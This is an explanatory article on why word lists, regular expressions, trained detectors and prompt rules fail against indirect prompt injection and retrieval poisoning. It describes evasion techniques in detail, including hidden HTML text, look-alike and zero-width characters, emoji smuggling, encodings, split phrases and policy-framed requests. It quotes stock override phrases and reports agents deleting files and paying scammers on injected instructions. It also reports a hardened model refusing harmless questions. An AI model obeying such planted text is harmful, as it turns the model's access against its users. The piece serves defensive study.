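# Why filters, allow and deny lists and prompt rules fail against indirect prompt injection and poisoned retrieval

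## What indirect prompt injection and retrieval poisoning are

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email, file or other text that the software will read while working for someone else. If the attack succeeds, the model follows those instructions as though its user had given them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model's input box.

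The amount of harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a false or slanted answer. An agent, a language model that can call tools to do things such as send mail, run commands or fetch pages, can forward private messages or delete files.

Retrieval poisoning overlaps with indirect prompt injection. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents from a collection and the model answers from them. Someone who can add to the collection can plant a document that the search step will fetch for a chosen question and that changes the model's answer or action. If the planted document contains instructions, it is also an indirect prompt injection. It may instead contain only a false statement for the model to repeat.

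### One sequence of tokens

An employee asks a company's calendar assistant to move Thursday's project meeting to Friday. Ordinary program code first assembles the model's input from a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and tools, followed by the employee's request. If the application has a document search, the code also adds the passages it found. The model then generates a call to a calendar tool. The code runs the call, appends the text of the calendar entry to the input, and feeds the whole input back to the model. This loop repeats until the model generates a final reply.

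Each piece of the model's input carries a role label. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for these inputs, lists four roles for chat models: system, user, assistant and tool. In that notation, a user message can contain observations and tool results as well as what a person typed, so even a correct label does not always show who wrote the text.

A tokenizer turns all of these pieces, along with their role markers, into one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a language model operates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the role markers as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. Training makes the model likely to treat text after a tool marker differently from text after a user marker, but does not guarantee it. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points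 out that a malicious tool result can imitate the system prompt and the role markers because tool output enters the same sequence.

A model converts every token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding in an instruction as in a quoted email, so the embedding doesn't indicate which of the two the word came from. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's architecture to rotate the embeddings of data, so that instructions and data differ from the first step. This makes the distinction easier for a model to learn, but the model still has to act on it.

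Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found a way to measure the missing boundary. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a short probe *x* that reads like a command. The separation score compares the model's output when the probe sits among the data with its output when the probe sits among the instructions:

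sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and E is the average over many such triples. A model that just concatenates its two inputs scores zero, because it receives the same string in both cases.

Zverev and colleagues estimated the score from outputs alone by using probes with a one-word answer. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model answered the question. They ran 9,160 examples on nine models. Among the probes that a model answered when they appeared in its instructions, the share it ignored when they appeared in the data ranged from 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) to 73.2% (Gemma-2B).

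Those models are old now, and the basic test was a little unfair because it put the data in the user's message, which chat models learn to obey. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but GPT-4 still carried out hundreds of probes that it was supposed only to process.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on newer models' internal activations to recognise which role tag surrounded a piece of text. The training text was identical under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When text sounded like a user but sat inside tool tags, the classifiers put the probability of "tool output" below 20%. That probability would be near 100% if the model relied on the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion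 was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

That last result is a correlation, and in a separate trial most of the models ignored nearly all plain injections. But Ye and colleagues suspect that such resistance comes more from memorised attack patterns than from understanding where the text came from. If so, the models would be less resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

### From GPT-3 to Bing Chat

Simon Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, followed an instruction inside the passage instead. Warning the model in the prompt that the passage might contain such tricks did not help. Willison saw this as a security problem because developers were building products on GPT-3 by appending user input to their own prompts.

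In those examples the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where the user is innocent and the text comes from elsewhere. They described several ways the text can arrive. An attacker can publish a web page and wait for a search to fetch it, email someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or poison the files that a document search uses. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting a passage with hidden instructions into the chat.

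Researchers tested indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat, which at the time could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions in the page that the browser did not display steered the conversation, usually for the rest of the session. Requests that Bing Chat's filters blocked when a user typed them got through when they were placed in a page. In a test on a mock assistant with access to email and an address book, one message caused the model to send the same instructions to the user's contacts. Another demonstration stored the injection in the assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant retrieved it in a later session.

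These demonstrations used 2023 systems and reported no success rates. The attack on code completion was weak, losing much of its effect inside larger programs. The observation behind the demonstrations still applies to current systems. Greshake and colleagues likened giving a model untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

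Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which it resembles. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program might build a query by pasting a visitor's user name between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the name early, and the database treats what follows as part of the command.

Parameterized queries fixed this. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database determines the query's structure before filling in the value, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

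Engineers dealt with older flaws of the same kind when they stopped trying to recognise bad input and changed the structure of their systems so that input could not become a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company LaunchSafe, gives two examples. Processors began marking regions of memory as non-executable, and web developers began encoding user input so that browsers would not parse it as markup.

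SQL allows this because it has a grammar that a parser can apply mechanically. English grammar doesn't separate commands from data. "Please delete the old agenda" is an instruction when the employee types it, but data when it appears in an email the model is summarizing. The model also isn't a parser. It is trained to follow instructions, and these can appear anywhere in its input.

People tried to adapt defences against SQL injection to prompts. Willison wanted an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but a reader pointed out that an OpenAI editing model already had one and still obeyed instructions in the data slot. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text in a quoted string, as a programmer would, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got past the quoting. In September 2022, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to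 beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had concluded that "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architecture then in use.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. David C accepts that they look similar, and gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. But the comparison can lead developers to expect a similar fix. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no separation between data and instructions, so the attack may never be completely fixable. The post therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and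 reconsidering the use of a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Disagreements about a defense often come from different assumptions about the attacker, so security researchers state those assumptions first. Here the attacker writes at least one document that the system will read. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defense, but controls neither the model nor the code around it. Narisetty and colleagues make essentially the same assumptions and treat web pages, tool results, files, email and stored memory as untrusted.

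*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the assumption that the attacker knows the defense to nineteenth-century cryptography. Under this assumption, a test should measure the strength of the defense without help from the attacker's ignorance. It also allows for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text against the particular defense until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

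Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is the victim, not the person trying to get around the developer's intentions. In this threat model, the user's own messages count as trustworthy, which is a simplification because a user can paste in a stranger's text without knowing what it contains.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The flaw described so far is in how the model handles text. It causes damage only when a system acts on the model's output with privileges the attacker lacks. Computer systems had this problem long before language models.

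Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

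The compiler used its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which permission applied to a given request. Hardy also considers having the compiler check file names, but rejects the idea because some users had good reason to write to the directory containing the billing file, and that directory also held other sensitive files.

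This kind of permission is called ambient authority. The program names an object and an operation, and the request succeeds because the program has the necessary rights, regardless of who wanted it done. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) attribute the weakness to the separation between knowing a resource's name and having the right to use it. Anyone can pass a name to a program, and if the program uses its own rights to act on the named resource, the person who supplied the name gets the use of those rights.

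An agent fits the description closely. Developers typically give it one account with access to the calendar, mail and shared files, so the file server receives the same delete call whether the employee requested it or a stranger's document prompted it. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler by making it state whose authority it was using, but a language model cannot reliably keep track of whose authority it is using.

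### A polite note in an invitation

In the calendar assistant example, the meeting that the employee wants to move began as an invitation from outside the company. The sender wrote the description, which contains the agenda, the dial-in details and, below them, a polite note that company policy requires deleting a certain planning file from the shared folder after each rescheduling.

The assistant has to read the invitation to move the meeting, so the note enters the token sequence along with the time and place. The model generates a call that moves the meeting, then a second call that deletes the file. The assistant's account has permission to delete files in that folder, so the code carries out the second call. The employee then reads that the meeting is now on Friday.

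The note contains no suspicious words. Companies do have retention policies, "delete" is an ordinary word in office mail, and the same sentence would be a legitimate rule in the system prompt. The note is a problem only because of who wrote it, and nothing in the text shows who that was.

The example is invented, and a given model might ignore the note or ask the employee first, but its elements appear in published research. Zverev and colleagues show an email assistant, built on a version of Phi-3, whose system prompt forbade it to act on requests in the emails. When a friendly, non-malicious email about a team-building event asked for a confirmation, the model generated the call to send one. The appeal to policy also has a precedent in one of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print, which presents the harmful steps as a validation that an access policy requires before the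 user's task can go ahead.

### Where a defense can sit

A developer can intervene at three places between the note and the deleted file.

Some defences check the incoming text before the assistant's model reads it. They use a pattern filter, such as a word list or regular expression, or a detector, which is a model trained to recognise injections. To stop this attack, the filter or detector must flag a sentence about file retention in the invitation.

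Developers can also place a defense in the prompt or the model. They can add a rule against following instructions in calendar entries, mark the invitation as data, or choose a model trained to rank the employee's words above a tool's output. The note still enters the sequence, so whether the attack works depends on how the model weighs it. Narisetty and colleagues call these defenses, and those applied to the incoming text, "in-band" because they work on the same channel that the attacker writes to.

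The last is the action, where ordinary code inspects the call to delete the file before it takes effect. The code may consult an allow list of permitted tools or a deny list of forbidden ones, or apply a capability-level control, a permission check on actions and data flows that holds no matter what the model was persuaded of. Without reading the note, such a check can determine whether a request to move a meeting authorizes deleting a file.

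## Word lists and regular expressions

The rules in a pattern filter can be plain phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", or regular expressions, which are formulas that each match a set of strings. For example, one regular expression can match "ignore" or "disregard", then up to three words, then "instructions" or "commands". These filters are fast and predictable, and the developer can look up which rule blocked a document.

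The filter extracts the text from a page, email or file and normalizes it so that differences in capitals or spacing don't matter. It then searches the text for every pattern on the list. Depending on the result, it blocks the document, removes the matching passage, or passes the text to the model. A mistake at any of these steps can let an attack through.

### Extracting the text

A browser turns a page's HTML into what a person sees. Extraction programs often just delete the HTML tags, which leaves any text a person would not see in the browser, such as white letters on a white background or a paragraph positioned far off the screen.

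Hidden text of this kind is common. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, plus two indexes of internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with a page. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of these injections were invisible on screen and 236 were visible. Most of the rest had disappeared from the pages. Email has the same weakness because many messages are HTML. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint on a summarizer with no defenses.

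A pattern filter can match white text as easily as black text, so hiding the text does not by itself defeat the filter. But deleting the HTML tags also deletes evidence that someone hid the text, which the model could have used. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages containing injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with the original HTML. That comparison overstates the benefit of HTML, because the HTML was so long that a fifth of those trials ended in errors. A structured snapshot of the rendered page also gave 1.1%, with few errors, so keeping the structure does seem to help.

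A worse problem arises when the filter and the model receive different text. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts aimed at automated ad reviewers. One attempt is encoded in a script that waits until the page has loaded and a delay has passed, then decodes the text and adds it to the page. A filter that scans the original source has no phrase to match, but an agent using a real browser can receive the decoded instruction. A filter therefore has to run on the exact text that the model will receive. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

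### Characters, encodings and languages

Characters with different numeric codes can look the same on screen. The Cyrillic "а" looks identical to the Latin "a" in most fonts, and a zero-width space is invisible. If an attacker puts either one inside a listed phrase, an exact comparison fails. The model's tokenizer also splits the altered word into unusual pieces, but a model trained on a lot of messy text can often still recover the intended word.

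Normalization fixes some of this. The standard Unicode compatibility forms convert full-width letters into ordinary ones, for example, but they leave Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces unchanged. A developer can write extra rules for those, but the rules need care because Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible joining characters in ordinary spelling.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, measured how well changes to characters evade detection. They applied twelve kinds of change to 476 injection prompts and tested the altered prompts on five detectors. They tested a sixth detector on jailbreaks only. The changes included replacing letters with digits, inserting zero-width characters, deleting random characters, and "emoji smuggling", which encodes text in invisible characters attached to an emoji.

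| Detector | Missed, original prompts | Missed, altered prompts (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% |

The first column shows that two of the detectors missed a large share of the unchanged prompts, so the Vijil and Meta results are the clearest evidence that the changes caused the failures. Emoji smuggling got past every detector every time.

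These are trained detectors, so the numbers don't transfer directly to pattern filters. A filter with good normalization would undo some of the changes. But a single deleted character inside a listed phrase defeats an exact match, even though deleting random characters was the least effective change against the detectors, at 26.8%. *Towards Action Hijacking of Large Language Model-based Agent* (2024) reports that splitting forbidden words into parts got past literal banned-word filters in 86.39% of cases.

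The figures from Hackett and colleagues measure whether altered text evades detection, but a successful attack also requires the model to understand the text and obey it. The researchers checked some altered prompts for this but say the question needs more rigorous testing. Upside-down text, for example, may evade every detector and still fail because the model can't read it.

Encodings cause a similar mismatch. Base64 rewrites any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The scam page that Unit 42 found used it along with several other encodings, sometimes one inside another. A filter can try to decode what it finds, but the developer must decide which strings to decode and how many layers to unwrap. Ordinary pages also contain plenty of Base64, often for images. The scam page repeated its command in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew as well. A list of English phrases would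 match none of those versions, but most current models can read all of them.

### Split and reworded instructions

Document search systems usually cut files into chunks before storing them. A filter that checks each chunk separately will miss a phrase that starts in one and ends in the next. Attackers can also split a phrase within a web page. Unit 42 found a command divided among several HTML elements. Each piece is harmless alone, but the pieces form a complete sentence when the extraction program joins their text.

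Running the filter on the assembled text catches a listed phrase that someone has split in two, but it misses an instruction whose pieces never form a listed phrase. For example, one passage might define "the usual cleanup" as deleting a certain file, and another, pages later, might ask for the usual cleanup.

Rewording is the harder problem. Khodayari and colleagues collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in alternative verbs, targets and identities to produce a list of 3,963 distinct phrases. They still warn that the list may miss implicit, obfuscated, non-English or previously unseen injections.

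The main obstacle for word lists and regular expressions is that people can always find another way to ask for something, so no finite list covers every request. One regular expression can match all thousand versions of a sentence that has three positions with ten possible words in each. But the attacker can choose a different sentence, or state that some step is required instead of giving an order. Trained detectors can do better here. When Hackett and colleagues replaced or misspelled individual words instead of disguising the characters throughout, Meta's detector missed only 2.76% of the injections.

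The note in the calendar invitation gets past the filter without any of these tricks. Its text is visible, in plain English and in one piece. The filter extracts it, finds no override phrase, and passes it to the assistant. After losing the planning file, the developer could add a rule for "policy" near "deleting". That rule would catch the same note next time, but it would also catch the company's own reminders about file retention and miss a new note that says "clear out" instead of "deleting".

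### Block, strip or pass

Word lists and regular expressions also match text that only discusses prompt injection, so a match alone isn't enough reason to block it. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches in the web crawl and confirmed 12,075 of them (43%) as injections. The false matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles. How much false matches matter in daily use depends on how rare real attacks are.

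Many of the confirmed injections weren't attacks on a user either. Site operators had written roughly four fifths of those in the crawl, often to protect copyrighted text or expose automated visitors. The Unit 42 article is a legitimate page that quotes injections, and it opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A strict filter would stop an assistant from summarizing it for a security team.

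Stripping the matching passage keeps the rest of the document available. However, "ignore previous instructions" is usually only the preamble to a request, and that request remains after the filter removes those three words. Removing text can also join the words on either side into a new listed phrase, so the filter has to repeat the search until nothing matches.

If a developer passes the document along with a warning, the model may still follow an injection, even one it detects. In six trials by Khodayari and colleagues, a model identified the malicious instruction and complied anyway, in one case by switching to German.

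### What searches of the web have found

The best argument for pattern filters is that many real injections are crude. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's guardrail system for agents, notes that override phrases tend to be explicit and repetitive, which suits them to pattern-based detection. Khodayari and colleagues found the same on the web, where 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a demand for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

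These texts also change slowly. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Searching for the texts takes little compute, because the researchers' algorithm looks for all 3,963 phrases in a single pass. They judged that trained detectors would need too much compute to run on more than a billion pages.

Two company reports from April 2026 found similar material. Google scanned several monthly versions of a public web archive and found that malicious injections increased 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, and the archive holds two to three billion pages a month, so the absolute increase is hard to know. Most of what it found was pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated.

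Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes payloads found by Forcepoint, including one that tried to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal and another that gave a command to delete files. Forcepoint's monitoring had flagged pages containing any of four phrases, which were two versions of "ignore previous instructions", "if you are an LLM" and "if you are a large language model". A filter with those phrases would catch the same pages. But one payload Sewani quotes addresses "an AI assistant", and the filter would miss it unless the page also contains one of the four phrases.

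Stock phrases dominate these reports because the researchers searched for them. Google first searched for popular injection phrases, then used a model and human reviewers to sort the results. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections tried to override the model's task directly, but they had built their search terms largely around such overrides. An invitation with a polite note about company policy would not have appeared in any of these collections. The counts are therefore a minimum for crude injections, and we can learn very little from them about how common subtle ones are.

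Crude injections also rarely work. Across all 5,200 trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the injection about 1.6% of the time, and small models accounted for most of the successes. So a phrase list mostly removes attacks that a stronger model would probably have ignored. It may still be useful for a small model, or as an easy way to reduce the number of attempts, but it offers much less protection against an attacker willing to rewrite the text. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal the data.

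Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, reported by early July 2026, that differ in how easily a phrase list could catch them. One used a fake site for a cryptocurrency service, with hidden text that told models to ignore previous directions and treat the site as authoritative. A list of override phrases has a good chance of catching that. The other used fake documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as the routine way to fix an error, and nothing in Zscaler's description of it would match such a list.

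Zscaler tested the fake documentation on an agent that could browse and make payments, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four of 26 models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the 26 judged the fake cryptocurrency site legitimate in at least one test, but none did when they also had the real site for comparison. The tasks were too different to compare the rates directly. Forcepoint and Zscaler both sell defenses against these attacks and end their reports by describing their own products' coverage, so independent tests would be welcome.

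It isn't clear whether the payment scam has earned anything from agents. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspects the attacker chose the low price to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts.

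## Trained injection detectors and the limits of judging text

To build a trained detector, a developer collects thousands of texts, labels each one as harmless or as an attack, and trains a model to predict the label. The model can recognise rewordings that nobody thought to put on a list of phrases to block. But it may also learn patterns in its examples that have little to do with attacks, and its only input is usually the text itself.

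### How developers build a detector

Most detectors start from an encoder, a kind of language model that converts a passage into numbers but doesn't generate text. Microsoft's DeBERTa is a common choice. The developer adds a final layer with one output for "harmless" and one for "attack", then adjusts the model on each labelled example to make the correct label more probable. The resulting detector is small and fast. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the model card for a widely used detector, lists versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, which take 92 and 19 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens.

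Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, published their detector's training data, which companies rarely do. They combined 20 public datasets into 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks. Because some formats hardly appeared among the attacks, they had GPT-4o-mini write a few hundred more attacks in 17 formats, including emails, log files and spreadsheets. The detector is now called PIGuard, which is also the title of the peer-reviewed version of the paper (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

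Developers also have to decide what counts as an attack. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident. Meta dropped that label from version 2 because it was "too broad to be useful". According to *LlamaFirewall*, the broader goal produced too many false alarms when the detector had no information about what the user wanted. Prompt Guard 2 flags a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The polite note in the calendar invitation doesn't do that, so the detector could miss it even when working as designed.

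Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports a similar limitation. It advises against running the detector on system prompts because of false alarms. That makes sense, since system prompts and injections are both instructions to a model.

Both detectors process at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of English. Meta tells developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces. The sample code on Protect AI's card cuts the text off at 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it without splitting the text first leaves the rest of a long document unchecked.

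### Choosing a threshold

The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system flags a text. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. The detection rate is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts flagged.

Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), a single figure that covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, but it caught only 21.2% of attacks at the threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless texts. Version 2 caught 97.5% at the same false-alarm rate, an improvement Meta attributes to a new training objective. These figures come from a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence of how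 well either version detects instructions hidden in documents.

For agents, a developer can set the threshold by how many legitimate tasks the detector causes the agent to fail. Meta did this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for tool-using agents, each paired with injections. When each detector was allowed to reduce the agent's utility by 3%, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, Protect AI's detector 22.2%, and deepset's 13.5%. *LlamaFirewall* reports a more modest result at a setting that reduced utility less. Prompt Guard 2 lowered the attack success rate, counted over test cases, from 17.6% to 7.5%, while utility fell from 47.7% to 47.0%.

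Meta ran these tests on recordings of ten models. Every attack used the same template, in which an "important" message interrupts the task. *LlamaFirewall* acknowledges that this is a narrow class of attacks and that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against others.

### Scores that change with the test set

Protect AI reports that its detector was 99.93% accurate on the evaluation set used during training and 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from other datasets, where it caught 99.74% of the attacks. The model card gives no false-alarm rate, but its other figures imply that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts.

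The detection rate was much lower in an outside test by Li and Liu. The same detector missed more than half of their attacks, which included injections embedded in emails, web pages and other documents. Li and Liu also asked a large model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each text was an injection.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless texts passed | Harmless texts with trigger words passed | Time per text |
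|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI v2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 710 ms |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |

Prompt Guard 1 caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. InjecGuard performed nearly as well as GPT-4o and was about 500 times faster, though Li and Liu were testing their own detector. GPT-4o missed a fifth of the attacks, but it's a 2024 model, and a current one would probably do better.

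Prompt Guard 2's results also depend on the test. *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, reports that the detector caught 97.3% of the attacks in a set called Gandalf. On a set from deepset, its F1 score was only 0.24, where 1 means it caught every attack and raised no false alarms. One likely reason is that the two sets define injection differently, and Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition fits Gandalf's much better than deepset's.

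### Learning the words instead of the intent

The "trigger words" column in the table comes from NotInject, a test that Li and Liu built to find out whether detectors react to single words. They selected words whose frequency rank was much higher in attacks than in harmless texts. A model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. In one example, a programmer asks whether it's safe to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's detector gave heavy weight to the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

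Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, explain why training produces this behaviour. Let *x* be a text, *z* its label (harmless or attack), and φ(*x*) some surface feature, such as whether the text contains "ignore". The trouble arises when

I(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ I(intent(*x*); *z*)

where I measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. If most attacks in the training data contain "ignore" and few harmless texts do, a model can get nearly every label right by checking for the word. Nothing in the training pushes it to work out what the writer wants.

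To test this, Li, Yu and colleagues removed the trigger words from the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three each, then compared how often detectors flagged the two versions. Protect AI's detector flagged 53.9% of the originals and 23.8% of the edited versions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5% and 1.7%. Both detectors were clearly reacting to the words. The deepset detector flagged about 87% of both versions, so it flags almost anything, with or without the trigger words.

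According to the paper's abstract, a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That overstates the evidence, because the sentences contained three such words and the comparison behind the figure used a different set of harmless prompts. Lakera's commercial detector flagged 66 of these 113 sentences (58.5%), which is puzzling because it had flagged only 42 of all 339 in the 2024 test. Lakera may have changed the product or its threshold since.

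Li, Yu and colleagues found another shortcut, this time in chat models trained to resist injection rather than in detectors. Attacks in the training data usually come at the end of the input, and the models learned to treat that position as a sign of an attack. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model trained with the StruQ method refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second.

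Developers can reduce a detector's reliance on trigger words. Li and Liu fed their trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

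This fixes false alarms about suspicious words in harmless text, but attacks may contain no suspicious words. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in the descriptions that tell an agent how to use its tools. The descriptions presented harmful steps as requirements, such as reading a system file before the tool could configure itself. Filters based on Llama Guard, a Meta model for moderating conversations, reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o by only 15.3%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded more often with the filter than without it. The paper suggests that the filter's prompt interfered with Gemini's refusals, but doesn't establish this. Llama Guard is also meant to catch harmful content, not injected instructions, so it was an odd choice for the test.

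*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the calendar note. A text says that after a new colleague joins, company procedure requires someone to collect the messages from every chat channel and send them to an outside address for an audit. The text got past PromptArmor, a defense that asks a large model to find and remove injections. The paper proposes a rival defense, so the researchers had a reason to look for such failures.

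### Ten poisoned documents in a million

Suppose a company runs a detector over 1,000,000 documents, 10 of them poisoned. The detector catches 99% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless documents, a better result than any in the table above.

It can expect to catch 9.9 of the 10 poisoned documents. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 harmless ones. Out of roughly 10,010 alarms, 9.9 are real, which is about 0.1%. In general, if π is the share of documents that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

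π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

With poisoning this rare, the result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would catch only a tenth of a document more on average, and there would still be 10,000 false alarms. For even half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than in the example. At the 9% implied by Protect AI's own figures, the example would have about 90,000 false alarms.

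The assumed rate of 10 in a million is in a realistic range. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed almost exactly 10 injections per million addresses in their web crawl, although that count misses subtle injections and includes many that weren't attacks on a user. An inbox that an attacker is targeting could have a far higher rate. If 1% of the documents were poisoned, about half of those the same detector flagged would actually be poisoned.

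False alarms are more likely on long documents. A 20-page file needs about 20 separate scans, and if each scan independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the file has an 18% chance of at least one. The real figure is probably lower because pages of the same document resemble each other, but a developer who tests the detector only on short prompts will still underestimate the false alarm rate for long files.

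The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged document. If a person reviews each one for a minute, the company spends about 167 hours to find ten documents, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. A web search that silently drops 1% of its results may lose very little, since other pages often contain the same information. Dropping an employee's email can do more harm, especially if the detector tends to flag the same kind of email each time.

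### The same email under two requests

Better training data could lower both error rates, but it can't supply information that is missing from the text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released.

If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is data, and the assistant should report it. If the user has asked the assistant to respond to new emails, the same question becomes a request to act on, and it conflicts with the rule in the system prompt. Kariyappa and Suh therefore define the instruction in a message *m* as a function of the message and its context *C*, which they write ψ<sub>I</sub>(*m*, *C*). The instruction is empty when the user wants a summary, and it is to reply with the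 release date when the user wants a response.

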